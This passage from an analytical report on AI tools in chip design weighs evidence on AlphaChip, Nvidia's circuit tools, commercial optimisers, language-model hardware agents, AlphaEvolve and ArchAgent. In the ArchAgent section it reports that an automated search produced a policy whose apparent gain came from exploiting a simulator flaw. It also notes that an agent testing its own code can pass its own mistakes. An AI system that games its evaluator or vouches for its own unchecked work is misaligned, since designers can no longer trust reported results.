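| 3 | −0.2% | −2.8% | +0.3% | 18 → 11 | 0.2 → 2.2 |
| 4 | −0.5% | +1.8% | −2.3% | 58 → 52 | 18 → 0.7 |
| 5 | −0.6% | +1.5% | −3.7% | 107 → 68 | 97 → 141 |
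| All five | −2.6% | −3.8% | −2.8% | – | – |

On every block, the latest signal in AlphaChip's layout was less late than in the human engineers' layout, but total lateness was worse on three of the five blocks. Most of the savings in area and power came from block 2. On the other four blocks together, AlphaChip saved 0.3% of the area and 0.9% of the power. Overall, its layouts were comparable to the engineers', and its clearest advantage was speed.

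Google also compared AlphaChip with two older methods. RePlAce, an academic program, treats components as electric charges that repel one another. It produced shorter wires than AlphaChip on three of the five blocks, but several of its layouts were unusable because signals arrived too late or the wiring was too congested. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but fewer as the search goes on. In the 2020 account, simulated annealing took 18 hours and produced wires 14% longer than AlphaChip's, with 24% more congestion.

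Google has used AlphaChip in several products. In a June 2021 update to their blog post *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) said that Google had used the method in production for its next TPUs. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium (the next TPU) and 7 in Axion (a general-purpose processor). Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that the layouts improved with each TPU generation and shortened the design cycle.

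These deployments are good evidence that the layouts meet production standards. Goldie and colleagues point out that Google has no reason to weaken a multi-billion-dollar product to defend a research paper. But we can't tell from the number of blocks how much slower or less efficient the TPUs would have been with other layouts.

### The dispute from 2022 to 2024

The first challenge came from inside Google, where a second group of researchers, including Igor Markov, argued in a manuscript that a better version of simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. According to Goldie and colleagues, a Google committee declined to publish the manuscript in 2022 because the experiments didn't support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip outperformed the improved annealing.

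Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, published an outside assessment of AlphaChip, which they later revised and expanded as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They tested AlphaChip on public designs, using code that Google had mostly released in January 2022, and found that simulated annealing and human experts did better. Kahng had helped develop RePlAce, the program that Google claimed to have surpassed. But Goldie and colleagues note that AlphaChip still beat RePlAce in the 2023 tests.

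Markov drew on both studies in a critique he posted in June 2023 and published in Communications of the ACM in November 2024. He argued that Google's results could not be reproduced and alleged cherry-picking, misreporting and probable leakage of test data into training in the paper. Goldie and colleagues deny all of this and say he offered no evidence. They also complain that he did not disclose his part in the 2022 manuscript or his job at Synopsys, which sells competing software.

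Nature attached an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and sent it through a second peer review. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum that clarified the methods. Goldie and colleagues say a Nature editor told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Nature's decision counts against the accusations of misconduct, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives.

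*That Chip Has Sailed* followed in November 2024 and mainly criticised the San Diego study. Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiments to address the criticisms, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the new version of their study in December 2025. This version is the most thorough test of AlphaChip outside Google, although it comes from a party to the dispute. Independent researchers have replicated its annealing results.

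### Initial placement and pre-training

Some critics suspected that AlphaChip owed part of its success to commercial software. Before AlphaChip starts, Google's procedure groups the standard cells into clusters, and it used rough positions from a commercial tool to balance the clusters' sizes. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues found that these positions shortened the final wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues replied that AlphaChip is never given the positions, and that the test had stacked every component in one corner, which made the clusters meaningless. When they left the positions out on a TPU block, the wire length hardly changed (5,133 instead of 5,176).

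The new San Diego experiments support Google on this point. AlphaChip's wires on a 7-nanometre version of Ariane were 5% shorter without initial positions than with them. There is no longer good evidence that AlphaChip depends on initial positions, though they could still affect results on larger blocks, since Ariane is small and each side tested only one design.

Google mainly objected that the 2023 study had skipped pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to testing a Go program that had never seen a game. The study also used 26 processes instead of 512 to generate training layouts, used 8 GPUs instead of 16, and stopped training too early on at least four designs. Cheng and colleagues answered that Google hadn't yet released scripts for pre-training, and that Google's own documentation described the results of training from scratch as comparable or better.

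For the new tests, they used a network that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in August 2024. They also increased the number of layout processes to 256 and trained for twice as long. They kept 8 GPUs because a later Google study had recommended that setup. On Google's version of Ariane, their runs scored slightly better than Google's own published run, which suggests they used the software correctly.

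Pre-training did help on BlackParrot, a larger processor design, where it shortened the wires by 16–31%, depending on the manufacturing process. The pre-trained network also succeeded on a design made of four copies of Ariane, where training from scratch failed completely. Google was therefore right that the 2023 study had tested a weakened AlphaChip.

AlphaChip still lost most of the comparisons. The table shows results for three designs on an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, after commercial software had completed each layout. Lower numbers are better.

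| Design | Macros | Measure | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Simulated annealing | Human experts | Commercial program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | Wire length (metres) | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| Ariane | 133 | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | 105 | 141 | 82 | 146 |
| BlackParrot | 220 | Wire length (metres) | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| BlackParrot | 220 | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | 1,449 | 425 | 357 | 240 |
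| MemPool Group | 324 | Wire length (metres) | 27.2 | 26.9 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| MemPool Group | 324 | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | 629 | 941 | 193 | 225 |

On the two larger designs, the human experts and the commercial program beat AlphaChip by a wide margin. The comparison with simulated annealing is closer than the paper's conclusion suggests. Across all nine tests, including those on two older processes, annealing produced shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip had less total lateness in six.

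Google could still argue that its pre-trained network had learned from TPU blocks, while the tests used general-purpose processors. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, Google recommends that users pre-train on their own blocks. Cheng and colleagues tried this with shifted and mirrored copies of the test design and got worse results than with Google's network. But copies of one design are a poor substitute for 20 different blocks. Nobody has published a test in which an outside company pre-trained AlphaChip on a large collection of its own designs, as Google does.

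The main San Diego tests also left out a better program for positioning the standard cells, which Google now recommends. Cheng and colleagues excluded it because they wanted to evaluate the method in the 2021 paper. Their results may therefore understate what AlphaChip can do today.

### Baselines and undisclosed data

The critics' oldest objection is that AlphaChip looked good in 2021 because Google compared it with weak alternatives. Modest changes can improve simulated annealing considerably. Cheng and colleagues gave it more kinds of moves and better starting layouts. They also ran 80 searches in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worse ones with copies of the best eight. This version scored better than AlphaChip in six of the nine tests.

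Annealing also used far less computing. For one version of BlackParrot, it needed 11 hours on one machine, while AlphaChip needed 64 hours on a GPU server and five other machines. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the annealing run would cost about $36 and the AlphaChip run about $2,100. Both sums are trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip, so the quality of the layout matters much more than the cost of computing it.

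Google's 2021 paper didn't compare AlphaChip with commercial layout programs. Goldie and colleagues consider such a comparison unfair because the programs' workings are secret and newer versions might have borrowed from AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested the 2019 version of Cadence's program, which predates AlphaChip's publication. On the 7-nanometre Ariane design, its wires were 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its signals arrived later.

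In May 2020 Google had engineers rank anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The test was sensibly designed and used chips that Google builds. But Google ran it internally, and Goldie and colleagues say that standard software licences prohibit them from publishing comparisons with the commercial programs.

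Both sides may be right about their own tests. AlphaChip could be better than commercial software on TPU blocks, which resemble the blocks it was trained on, and worse on other designs. Settling this would require data that Google hasn't released. The five blocks in the Nature paper are proprietary, and parts of the code are available only as compiled programs, without the source code. Goldie and colleagues respond that they have released everything needed to run the method, and that the San Diego group failed to share its own circuit files despite more than ten requests. Cheng and colleagues have since published more test designs and all their scripts, though results on one commercial process remain partly hidden to protect the foundry.

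As of November 2025, there was no known published reproduction of the Nature results by outsiders. Google says another team inside the company reproduced them before the code was released. It is therefore reasonably clear that AlphaChip works at Google, but it has not been proven to outperform the best alternatives on the same blocks.

### A better score and a better layout

The new experiments also suggest a reason for AlphaChip's mixed results. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane and ranked them by score and by their final properties. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, but only 0.09 for total lateness and 0.05 for the latest signal. The score is therefore almost useless for predicting timing, at least among layouts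 that are already good.

Goldie and colleagues had responded to a similar result in 2023 by noting that the correlations were weak but mostly positive, and that language models also learn from a noisy signal. This is a fair point about training in general, but a search that optimises a poor proxy very well can produce a layout that is good only by that proxy.

The weights make this more likely. The San Diego tests gave congestion and density a weight of 0.5 each and wire length a weight of 1. For Google's published Ariane run, the sum was

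0.098 + 0.5 × 0.868 + 0.5 × 0.511 = 0.787,

where 0.098 is the wire length on the program's own scale. Wire length therefore made up only 12% of the total. Human layouts scored much worse on congestion, yet commercial software could complete the wiring on them just as well. AlphaChip may have lengthened wires to avoid congestion that wouldn't have caused any trouble.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), from Nanjing University and Huawei, reports that programs trained mainly to shorten wires often produce worse layouts than experts do. Experts also consider factors such as power delivery and the free space that macros need around them. The paper proposes using expert layouts to learn the score that programs are trained to improve.

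### Adders and standard cells

The mismatch between score and result is easier to avoid on small circuits, because software can evaluate them fully during training. Nvidia did this with adders, which occur throughout a chip's arithmetic units.

When a circuit adds two numbers, it has to work out for each bit whether the lower bits produce a carry. It can do this one bit at a time, which is slow but takes few gates, or combine the carries of many bits in parallel, which is faster but takes more gates and wires. A huge number of networks, called parallel prefix circuits, fall between these extremes, and designers traditionally choose from a few well-known patterns.

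In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained a reinforcement-learning program to build these networks without human examples. During training, logic synthesis software measured the area and delay of the program's circuits. At the same delay, the program's adders were up to 16.0% smaller than existing designs for 32-bit numbers and up to 30.2% smaller for 64-bit numbers. They were also smaller and faster than adders from a commercial tool. Roy and colleagues work at Nvidia and measured these gains themselves. However, designers want adders with low area and delay, so these results depend less on a questionable proxy measure than AlphaChip's do.

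Nvidia has also automated the layout of standard cells. Each new process needs a new library of these cells, and every cell has to follow the foundry's layout rules. Nvidia's NVCell program uses reinforcement learning to arrange the transistors in a cell and to repair wiring that breaks the rules. *NVCell* (2021) reports that the program produced correct layouts for over 92% of more than 1,000 cells from an industrial library. Of these, 15% were narrower than the existing versions, under 2% were wider and the rest were the same width. Some of the reduction in width may have been easy to achieve, since the library's designers hadn't tried to make every cell as narrow as possible.

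NVCell had trouble with complex cells that store data, such as those with several flip-flops. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) describes a language model that suggests which transistors to keep together before NVCell lays out the cell. On a set of these cells for a 2-nanometre process, the combination made cells up to 19.4% smaller than an earlier automated method did and increased the number of correct layouts by 23.5%. This doesn't show whether the cells were smaller than those designed by people.

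The larger benefit may be in labour. Nvidia's Bill Dally has claimed that a cell library that used to take eight engineers ten months now takes one overnight run, which would save 80 engineer-months for each new process. The 2021 version of NVCell couldn't have done this alone, because it failed on some cells and couldn't handle those that span more than one row. The claim is plausible for a later version, but it comes from the program's developer.

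### Commercial optimisers

Most chip companies buy electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out their chips rather than writing their own. This software has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells and how much effort to spend on late signals. Engineers traditionally choose some settings, run the software for hours or days, look at the result and try again. Synopsys's DSO.ai, introduced in 2020, and Cadence's Cerebrus, introduced in 2021, automate this cycle. They run many versions of a design in parallel and use machine learning to choose the next settings to try.

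Unlike AlphaChip, these programs leave placement and routing to conventional software. They can also score each attempt by the power, timing and area that the software reports, so they don't need a quick substitute for those measurements. The disadvantages are that every attempt takes a lot of computation and that the result can't be better than the conventional software allows.

The published figures for gains from commercial AI chip-design tools come from the companies that sell them and their customers. In 2023 Synopsys announced that customers had used DSO.ai for 100 commercial tape-outs and reported up to 25% lower power and more than three times the productivity. One customer, SK Hynix, reported a 15% reduction in cell area on one project. Cadence claimed at launch that Cerebrus gave up to 10 times the productivity and up to 20% better power, performance and area. "Up to" figures describe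 the most successful project, and customers who saw no benefit have little reason to announce it.

Independent tests are scarce, partly because of the licence terms that also kept Google from publishing its comparison. Cheng and colleagues credit Cadence and Synopsys with relaxing their rules since 2022, so that researchers can now share the scripts they use with commercial software, but they state that they did not benchmark the commercial tools. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a reported gain comes from machine learning and how much engineers could have achieved by using the same computing power to try more settings.

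### Why gains on one block shrink on the whole chip

A large improvement to one circuit often means a small improvement to the chip, because the rest of the chip stays the same. For area and power, the saving on the whole chip is the sum, over all its parts, of

(the part's share of the total) × (the saving on that part).

Suppose Nvidia's method makes the 32-bit adders in an AI chip 16% smaller. If adders take up 10% of each matrix unit, the unit shrinks by 1.6%. If matrix units take up 30% of the die, the die shrinks by 0.16 × 0.10 × 0.30, or about 0.5%. Both shares are assumptions, but even if both were twice as large, the die would shrink by less than 2%.

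The same effect appears in Google's results. AlphaChip reduced the area of block 2 by 16.3%, but block 2 made up only 14% of the area of the five test blocks. This saving reduced their total area by 2.3%, and savings in the other four blocks brought the reduction to only 2.6%. A whole TPU has dozens of blocks, many of which AlphaChip didn't lay out. SK Hynix's 15% reduction in cell area likewise made the die only 5% smaller.

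Shortening a block's wires cuts its power use by a smaller percentage. In one of the San Diego tests, on a 12-nanometre version of BlackParrot, the commercial program's wires were 34% shorter than AlphaChip's, but the block used only 5% less power. Transistors and memories also draw power, and shorter wires do little to reduce it. If blocks like this one drew half of a chip's power, the saving for the chip would be 2.5%.

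Speed works differently, because the slowest part limits the speed of everything that shares its clock. If the slowest signals in a chip's three blocks take 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45 nanoseconds, the chip can run at 1/0.50, or 2.00 gigahertz. A program that cuts the first block's delay by 10%, to 0.45 nanoseconds, would allow that block to run at 2.22 gigahertz. But the second block still needs 0.48 nanoseconds, so the chip reaches only 2.08 gigahertz, a gain of 4% instead of 11%. Speeding up only the third block would not make the chip faster.

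Improving a part helps the whole chip more when the chip uses that part widely. A better matrix unit design improves every copy on a chip that has hundreds of them, and a better cell library affects all of the logic. Even then, the average improvement matters more than the largest one. If 15% of the cells in a library became 10% narrower and designers used every cell equally often, the logic would shrink by 1.5%. A die that is half logic would shrink by about 0.75%.

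Savings in labour also shrink when measured against a whole chip project. The 80 engineer-months that Dally mentions are a large saving for the team that draws standard cells. But 300 engineers working on a chip for two years put in 7,200 engineer-months, so the standard cell library accounts for about 1% of the effort, or less if several chips share it.

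## Language-model agents that write and check chip designs

The newest chip design tools are agents, language models that can run other software, read its output and decide what to do next. Unlike layout optimisers, which don't change what a chip does, agents write the RTL code that defines the chip's function. They also write the tests that check this code. A mistake in the RTL can make the chip compute wrong answers, so the agents' usefulness depends on how well their work is checked.

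### Writing, testing and revising

An agent starts from a specification, a document that describes what a circuit should do. It writes the RTL and a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It then runs a simulator. If an output is wrong, the simulator reports which signal had the wrong value and when. The agent reads the report, edits the code and runs the simulation again until every test passes or it runs out of time.

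The agent can also use a formal checker. If the checker fails to prove a property, it may return a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks the property, which the agent can use to find the fault.

Feedback makes a large difference. *AgentDV* (2026) tested agents on nine circuits. The language model Claude failed to produce a working test environment when it had only one attempt, but with repeated feedback, an average of 80.9% of its tests ran and passed.

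Verification suits this method because many simulations finish quickly and return a clear pass or fail. Physical layout is much harder. Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that some layout tools run for days or weeks. An agent that waits ten minutes for a simulation can try 144 changes in a day, while one that waits three days for a layout can try ten in a month. Layout results also involve trade-offs. A new layout that uses 3% less power but 2% more area may be better for some products and worse for others.

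### A bug that passes the tests

A pass means only that the tests found no fault. Consider a FIFO (first in, first out), a small queue that passes data from one part of a chip to another. Its specification requires every value that enters to come out once, in the same order. Suppose the RTL contains this faulty rule:

store the new value only if it differs from the previous one.

| Values that enter | Values that should come out | Values that come out | Result |
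|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5, 2 | 3, 8, 5, 2 | 3, 8, 5, 2 | Pass |
| 3, 8, 8, 2 | 3, 8, 8, 2 | 3, 8, 2 | Fail |

A testbench that never sends the same value twice in a row will pass this circuit. Random testing may also miss the bug. Two consecutive random 32-bit numbers match only once in 4.3 billion pairs, so a million random inputs would have about a 0.02% chance of exposing it. In real use, the bug could appear almost immediately, because a plain white image contains long runs of identical values.

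Engineers often judge a testbench by its coverage, such as the share of code lines that run during the tests. The faulty rule runs every time a value enters the queue, so line coverage can reach 100% without revealing the bug. A formal checker would find the bug if someone had specified that the queue must never lose a value, but it checks only the properties it is given.

If an agent that writes both the circuit and the tests misreads the specification, it may put the same error into both, and the faulty circuit will then pass. Independent tests are therefore much better evidence of an agent's ability than its report that its own tests passed.

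### Scores on hardware-code benchmarks

VerilogEval, one of the most widely used benchmarks, tests whether a model can turn a short description of a circuit into code in Verilog, a common language for RTL. Its second version has 156 tasks, according to *Kolpona* (2026). GPT-4o solved 63% of them in an early test, but the best systems now score above 95%. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) notes that the solutions average only 16 lines of code, so the benchmark can no longer separate good systems from very good ones.

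Nvidia built a harder successor, CVDP, described in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025). About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, of which 783 passed quality checks. They cover 13 kinds of work, including changing existing RTL, fixing bugs and writing tests. The models have no access to the grading code. The table shows results for two of the strongest models of mid-2025, which had one attempt at each problem and no tools.

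| CVDP task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write RTL from a specification | 48% | 44% |
| Modify existing RTL | 45% | 37% |
| Fix a bug | 53% | 45% |
| Write test inputs | 25% | 16% |
| Write assertions (properties to check) | 19% | 12% |
| Write the code that checks outputs | 6% | 10% |
| All code-writing tasks | 34% | 29% |

The models were worst at writing tests, and often produced invalid testbench code. Writing a good test isn't easy, even though verification gives an agent clear feedback.

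These models are now several generations old, and agents can run tools and correct their own mistakes. In May 2026, *Trace2Skill* reported that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each solved 12 of 24 CVDP tasks. With so few tasks, each agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The sample also left out the test-writing tasks on which the 2025 models did worst.

Other recent results are hard to compare because researchers give their agents different amounts of help. *Kolpona* runs up to ten agents on each hardware task, selects one design and counts the whole process as a single attempt. The system in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) runs the benchmark's own grader after each attempt and keeps any version that passes. The paper reports a score of 100% on ChipBench, a newer benchmark with more complex circuits. The result shows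 that the agent can use good feedback, but engineers designing a new chip don't start with a finished set of tests that defines the right answer.

*GateTruth* (2026) audits the tests behind such benchmarks and includes 60 main tasks of its own. GPT-5 solved 43 of them and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 42, so scores depend heavily on the choice of problems, even on short design tasks.

### Fixing bugs in real projects

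*HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 417 bugs from six open-source hardware projects. For each bug, the agent received a bug report and the project's full code, and had six hours to produce a fix. The project's simulation tools then checked the agent's fix with a test that the original code had failed and the developers' own fix had passed.

The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in Codex, fixed 70.7% of the bugs, but its results varied widely:

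| Project | Type of design | Lines of code | Bugs | Fixed by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | Processor core | 403,000 | 35 | 97% |
| Caliptra | Security block | 364,000 | 16 | 94% |
| Ibex | Processor core | 551,000 | 35 | 91% |
| XiangShan | High-performance processor | 117,000 | 54 | 69% |
| OpenTitan | Complete security chip | 1,540,000 | 245 | 64% |
| Rocket Chip | Generator of processor designs | 47,000 | 32 | 63% |

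The smallest project had the lowest score, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Rocket Chip and XiangShan use Chisel, a less common hardware language, which may have made them harder. OpenTitan combines many blocks, and a fix there may require matching changes to the RTL, configuration files and tests. OpenTitan also has 59% of the bugs, so it has the most weight in the overall score. If every project counted equally, GPT-5.4 would score 80%.

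These results come from tasks much closer to engineering work than VerilogEval's, but they may overstate the agents' ability. The developers' fixes were public, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Someone had also already noticed each bug and described its symptoms, whereas on a new chip, finding the bug is often the harder part.

### Building a complete test environment

*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find bugs that nobody has reported. Its 95 tasks use designs of 142 to 22,722 lines of code. The agent receives the specification and a list of the circuit's inputs and outputs, but can't see the RTL. It must list the features that need testing, plan the tests, build the testbench and write a reference model, which is a program that predicts the correct outputs. The agent can simulate the correct design while it works.

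The researchers then run the testbench on ten faulty versions of the design. A faulty FIFO might drop repeated values, as in the example above, while a faulty encryption circuit might not reset its counter when it reuses a key. A testbench can catch the encryption fault only if it runs a second encryption with the same key and a new starting value.

The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, succeeded on 20 of the 95 tasks, or 21%. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code succeeded on 16. Qian and colleagues found that high coverage often didn't lead to good bug detection. Many failures began with an incomplete list of features, because an agent that overlooks a requirement at the start is unlikely to test it later.

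A testbench passes only if it compiles, accepts the correct design, catches faulty ones and reaches sufficient coverage, and if its reference model predicts every output correctly. An agent that met each of these five conditions 73% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed on only 21% of tasks. A failed testbench could therefore still save an engineer a lot of work, but the result is strong evidence against leaving the verification of a new design entirely to an agent.

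*AgentDV* reports a pass rate of 80.9%, which measures the share of generated tests that ran successfully, not how many bugs they could find. On one circuit, tests written by the language model Qwen had a pass rate of 73%, compared with 36% for Claude's, even though Claude's tests exercised more of the design.

| Benchmark | Task | Size of the design or project | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | Write a small circuit | 16 lines on average | Over 95% |
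| CVDP, 24-task sample | Write, modify or fix RTL | 43 lines on average in a related subset | 50% |
| HWE-Bench | Fix a reported bug | 47,000 to 1.5 million lines | 71% |
| DVBench | Build a complete test environment | 142 to 22,722 lines | 21% |

The scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. Still, success on a 16-line exercise is weak evidence that an agent can verify an industrial design.

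### AlphaEvolve's circuit and software improvements

Some systems use language models to search for better designs rather than to implement a specification. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a database of programs and repeatedly prompts language models to improve them. An automatic evaluator scores each new version. The highest-scoring versions become starting points for further changes, so the method works only if software can score the results.

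Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. The system rewrote the Verilog to remove unnecessary bits, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip after engineers checked it. But the technical paper, *AlphaEvolve*, adds that synthesis tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. The finished chip would therefore probably have been much the same without the system.

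Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the AlphaEvolve system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In the same update, chief scientist Jeff Dean calls one of the system's circuits "counterintuitive yet efficient", but Google gives no figures for area, power or speed. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*.

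Google has published better evidence for AlphaEvolve's effect on software. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Large matrices don't fit into the chip's fast memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes, which made one kernel 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

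The two figures imply that this kernel accounted for about 5% of training time. A 23% increase in speed reduces the kernel's running time by 1 − 1/1.23, or 19%, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a widely used GPU kernel for language models, 32% faster in one configuration.

Faster kernels don't raise a chip's peak speed. Suppose a chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second, but a kernel reaches only 500 trillion because the arithmetic units often wait for data. A 23% improvement raises the kernel's speed to 615 trillion, and better software could at most double the original 500 trillion. Trends in peak FLOP/s therefore don't include these gains, but developers benefit from them right away on chips they already own.

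### ArchAgent's cache policies

*ArchAgent* applies AlphaEvolve to an earlier stage of chip design, when architects decide how a processor should work. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used it to design cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data a processor is likely to need again. When the cache is full, the policy decides which data to remove. A simple policy called LRU removes whatever the processor hasn't used for the longest time.

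ArchAgent rewrote the cache replacement policy in a software model of a processor, and a simulator measured how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle. On recordings of Google's data-center programs running on four cores, the processor ran 8.2% faster with the policy ArchAgent found in a two-day search than with the least recently used (LRU) policy. The best earlier policy gave a 2.9% gain over LRU, 5.3 percentage points less than ArchAgent's.

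Progress was slower on SPEC 2006, a set of standard programs that researchers have studied for years. An 18-day search produced a policy 0.9% faster than the previous best, Mockingjay. Earlier policies already achieved about 90% of the best possible hit rate on these programs, which left less to gain. On Google's programs, Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than plain LRU. ArchAgent's larger gain on Google's programs probably reflects how little researchers had explored them as much as it reflects ArchAgent's ability.

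Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent was three to five times as fast as the people who designed earlier policies for SPEC. They compared the length of the automated search with those designers' own estimates of how long their work had taken. The final tests used the same programs as the search, in longer runs, so the gains could be smaller on other programs.

One early policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3–4%, but it exploited a flaw in the simulator. When the policy did not store a piece of data in the cache, the simulator should have sent the data to main memory but dropped it instead. The simulated processor ran faster because it skipped work that a real one would have to do. The simulator had a check against this, but the researchers' faster build had removed it.

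People also had to check that the policies could be built, because the simulator doesn't estimate a circuit's area or maximum clock speed. A policy that lets a processor complete 1% more instructions per cycle still makes the processor slower overall if the extra logic slows the clock by 2%. ArchAgent's results all come from simulations of general-purpose processors, so they don't show a similar gain for AI chips, where most of the work is matrix arithmetic.

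A later version worked on prefetching, in which a processor guesses what data it will need and fetches it early. *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the rules of a 2026 design contest and tested the result on data that the search had not used. In under two months, the system produced a design that was 0.3% faster than the human winner's. The design did best on single-core processors with slow memory, where it was 4.6% faster than the contest's starting design, compared with 2.6% for the winner's.

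Its gains on multi-core processors were limited, mainly because those simulations are slow. Even a single-core evaluation could take 12 hours or more. Slow evaluation also limits agents in physical layout, where they can write new candidates much faster than the software can evaluate them.

### What the software vendors claim

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate the market for chip design software, all sell agents that run their existing simulators and checkers. Tom's Hardware collected their claims from 2026. A dash means the claim has no clear baseline.

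| Company and date | Claimed gain | Task | Baseline | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, June | Over 40× | One round of RTL validation | A typical five-week round | Unclear (deployment at Nvidia) |
| Cadence, February | Up to 10× | Front-end design and verification tasks | – | Cadence |
| Cadence, February | About 10× "in some areas" | Verification effort | – | Altera, a customer |
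| Synopsys, March | 2×, up to 5× in select cases | From specification to verified RTL | A team working for four to six months | Synopsys |
| Synopsys, July | Up to 50× | Time to validated RTL | Synopsys's own tools without agents | Synopsys |
| Synopsys, July | 25–40% | Length of a debugging cycle | – | Synopsys, in early evaluations |
| Synopsys, September | 10–30% | Productivity in writing RTL | – | Fujitsu, a customer |
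| Siemens, July | More than 10× | Measuring the speed and power of library cells | – | Siemens |

The figures range from 10% to 50-fold largely because they describe different tasks. Synopsys's 50-fold and twofold claims can both be true. If validation took half the time from specification to verified RTL, and agents made it 50 times as fast, the whole process would take 0.5 + 0.5/50, or 51%, of its former time, a speedup of just under twofold.

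Much of the gain in validation probably comes from agents sorting and explaining failed tests. Companies had already automated the simulations, but the process often stopped until an engineer could read the results. An agent can start reading them immediately and investigate many failures in parallel.

None of these figures comes from an independent test. AMD, the only evaluator that Synopsys named in July, has endorsed the product but published no analysis. The customers' figures are smaller than the vendors' largest, but they also appeared in the vendors' press releases.

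Cadence and Synopsys also rate their agents' autonomy on scales from 1 to 5, while Siemens doesn't use numbered levels. Cadence and Synopsys both claim to have reached level 5 in some form, but each defines its own levels. Knoth described Cadence's demonstration as "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and put most of the company's agent technology at level 4. Synopsys says people will still make the important approval decisions.

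### Redwood

Architect Labs, which announced an AI accelerator called Redwood in August 2026, claims the most autonomy for its AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, two human architects wrote the specification. The company says its AI then wrote and verified the RTL and produced the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. The project took less than two weeks, and the design can run AI models with more than a billion parameters.

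But Architect Labs has never taped out Redwood. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. This is a meaningful test because the logic has to work well enough to run a real model. It can still miss rare bugs like the one in the FIFO, and it can't show how fast or efficient a dedicated chip would be, because an FPGA has different circuits and wiring.

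Architect Labs projects that a version of Redwood made on a Samsung 8-nanometre process would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running AI models in devices such as robots. To test this projection, the company would have to complete the physical design, pass sign-off and pay a foundry to make the chip. It did none of this in the two weeks.

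## Whether AI has shortened the path to a finished chip

A tool that makes one task ten times faster may barely shorten a chip project, because the other tasks still take as long as before. Computer architects use Amdahl's formula to calculate the overall effect of speeding up one part of a process:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the total time that the part takes up, s is how many times faster it becomes and S is the speedup of the whole.

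Suppose a chip project takes 30 months and AI does 12 months of that work ten times faster, so p is 0.4 and s is 10. The 12 months shrink to 1.2, the other 18 stay the same, and the project takes 19.2 months, a speedup of 1.56. If AI did the same work instantly, the project would still take 18 months, a speedup of 1.67.

The formula holds only if tasks follow one another, but many tasks in a chip project overlap. If verification takes 12 months and physical design takes 10 months over the same period, making verification ten times faster saves only two months. AI can also save time without speeding up any task, for example by finding a serious bug before tape-out, which spares the team another set of masks and another wait of several months for the factory. Claims about single tasks, such as those of the software vendors, therefore can't show how much sooner a chip will be ready.

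### Jalapeño's two clocks

The most prominent case in working silicon is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. It runs language models but isn't meant for training them. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, which helps other companies build their own chips, and announced it in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip.

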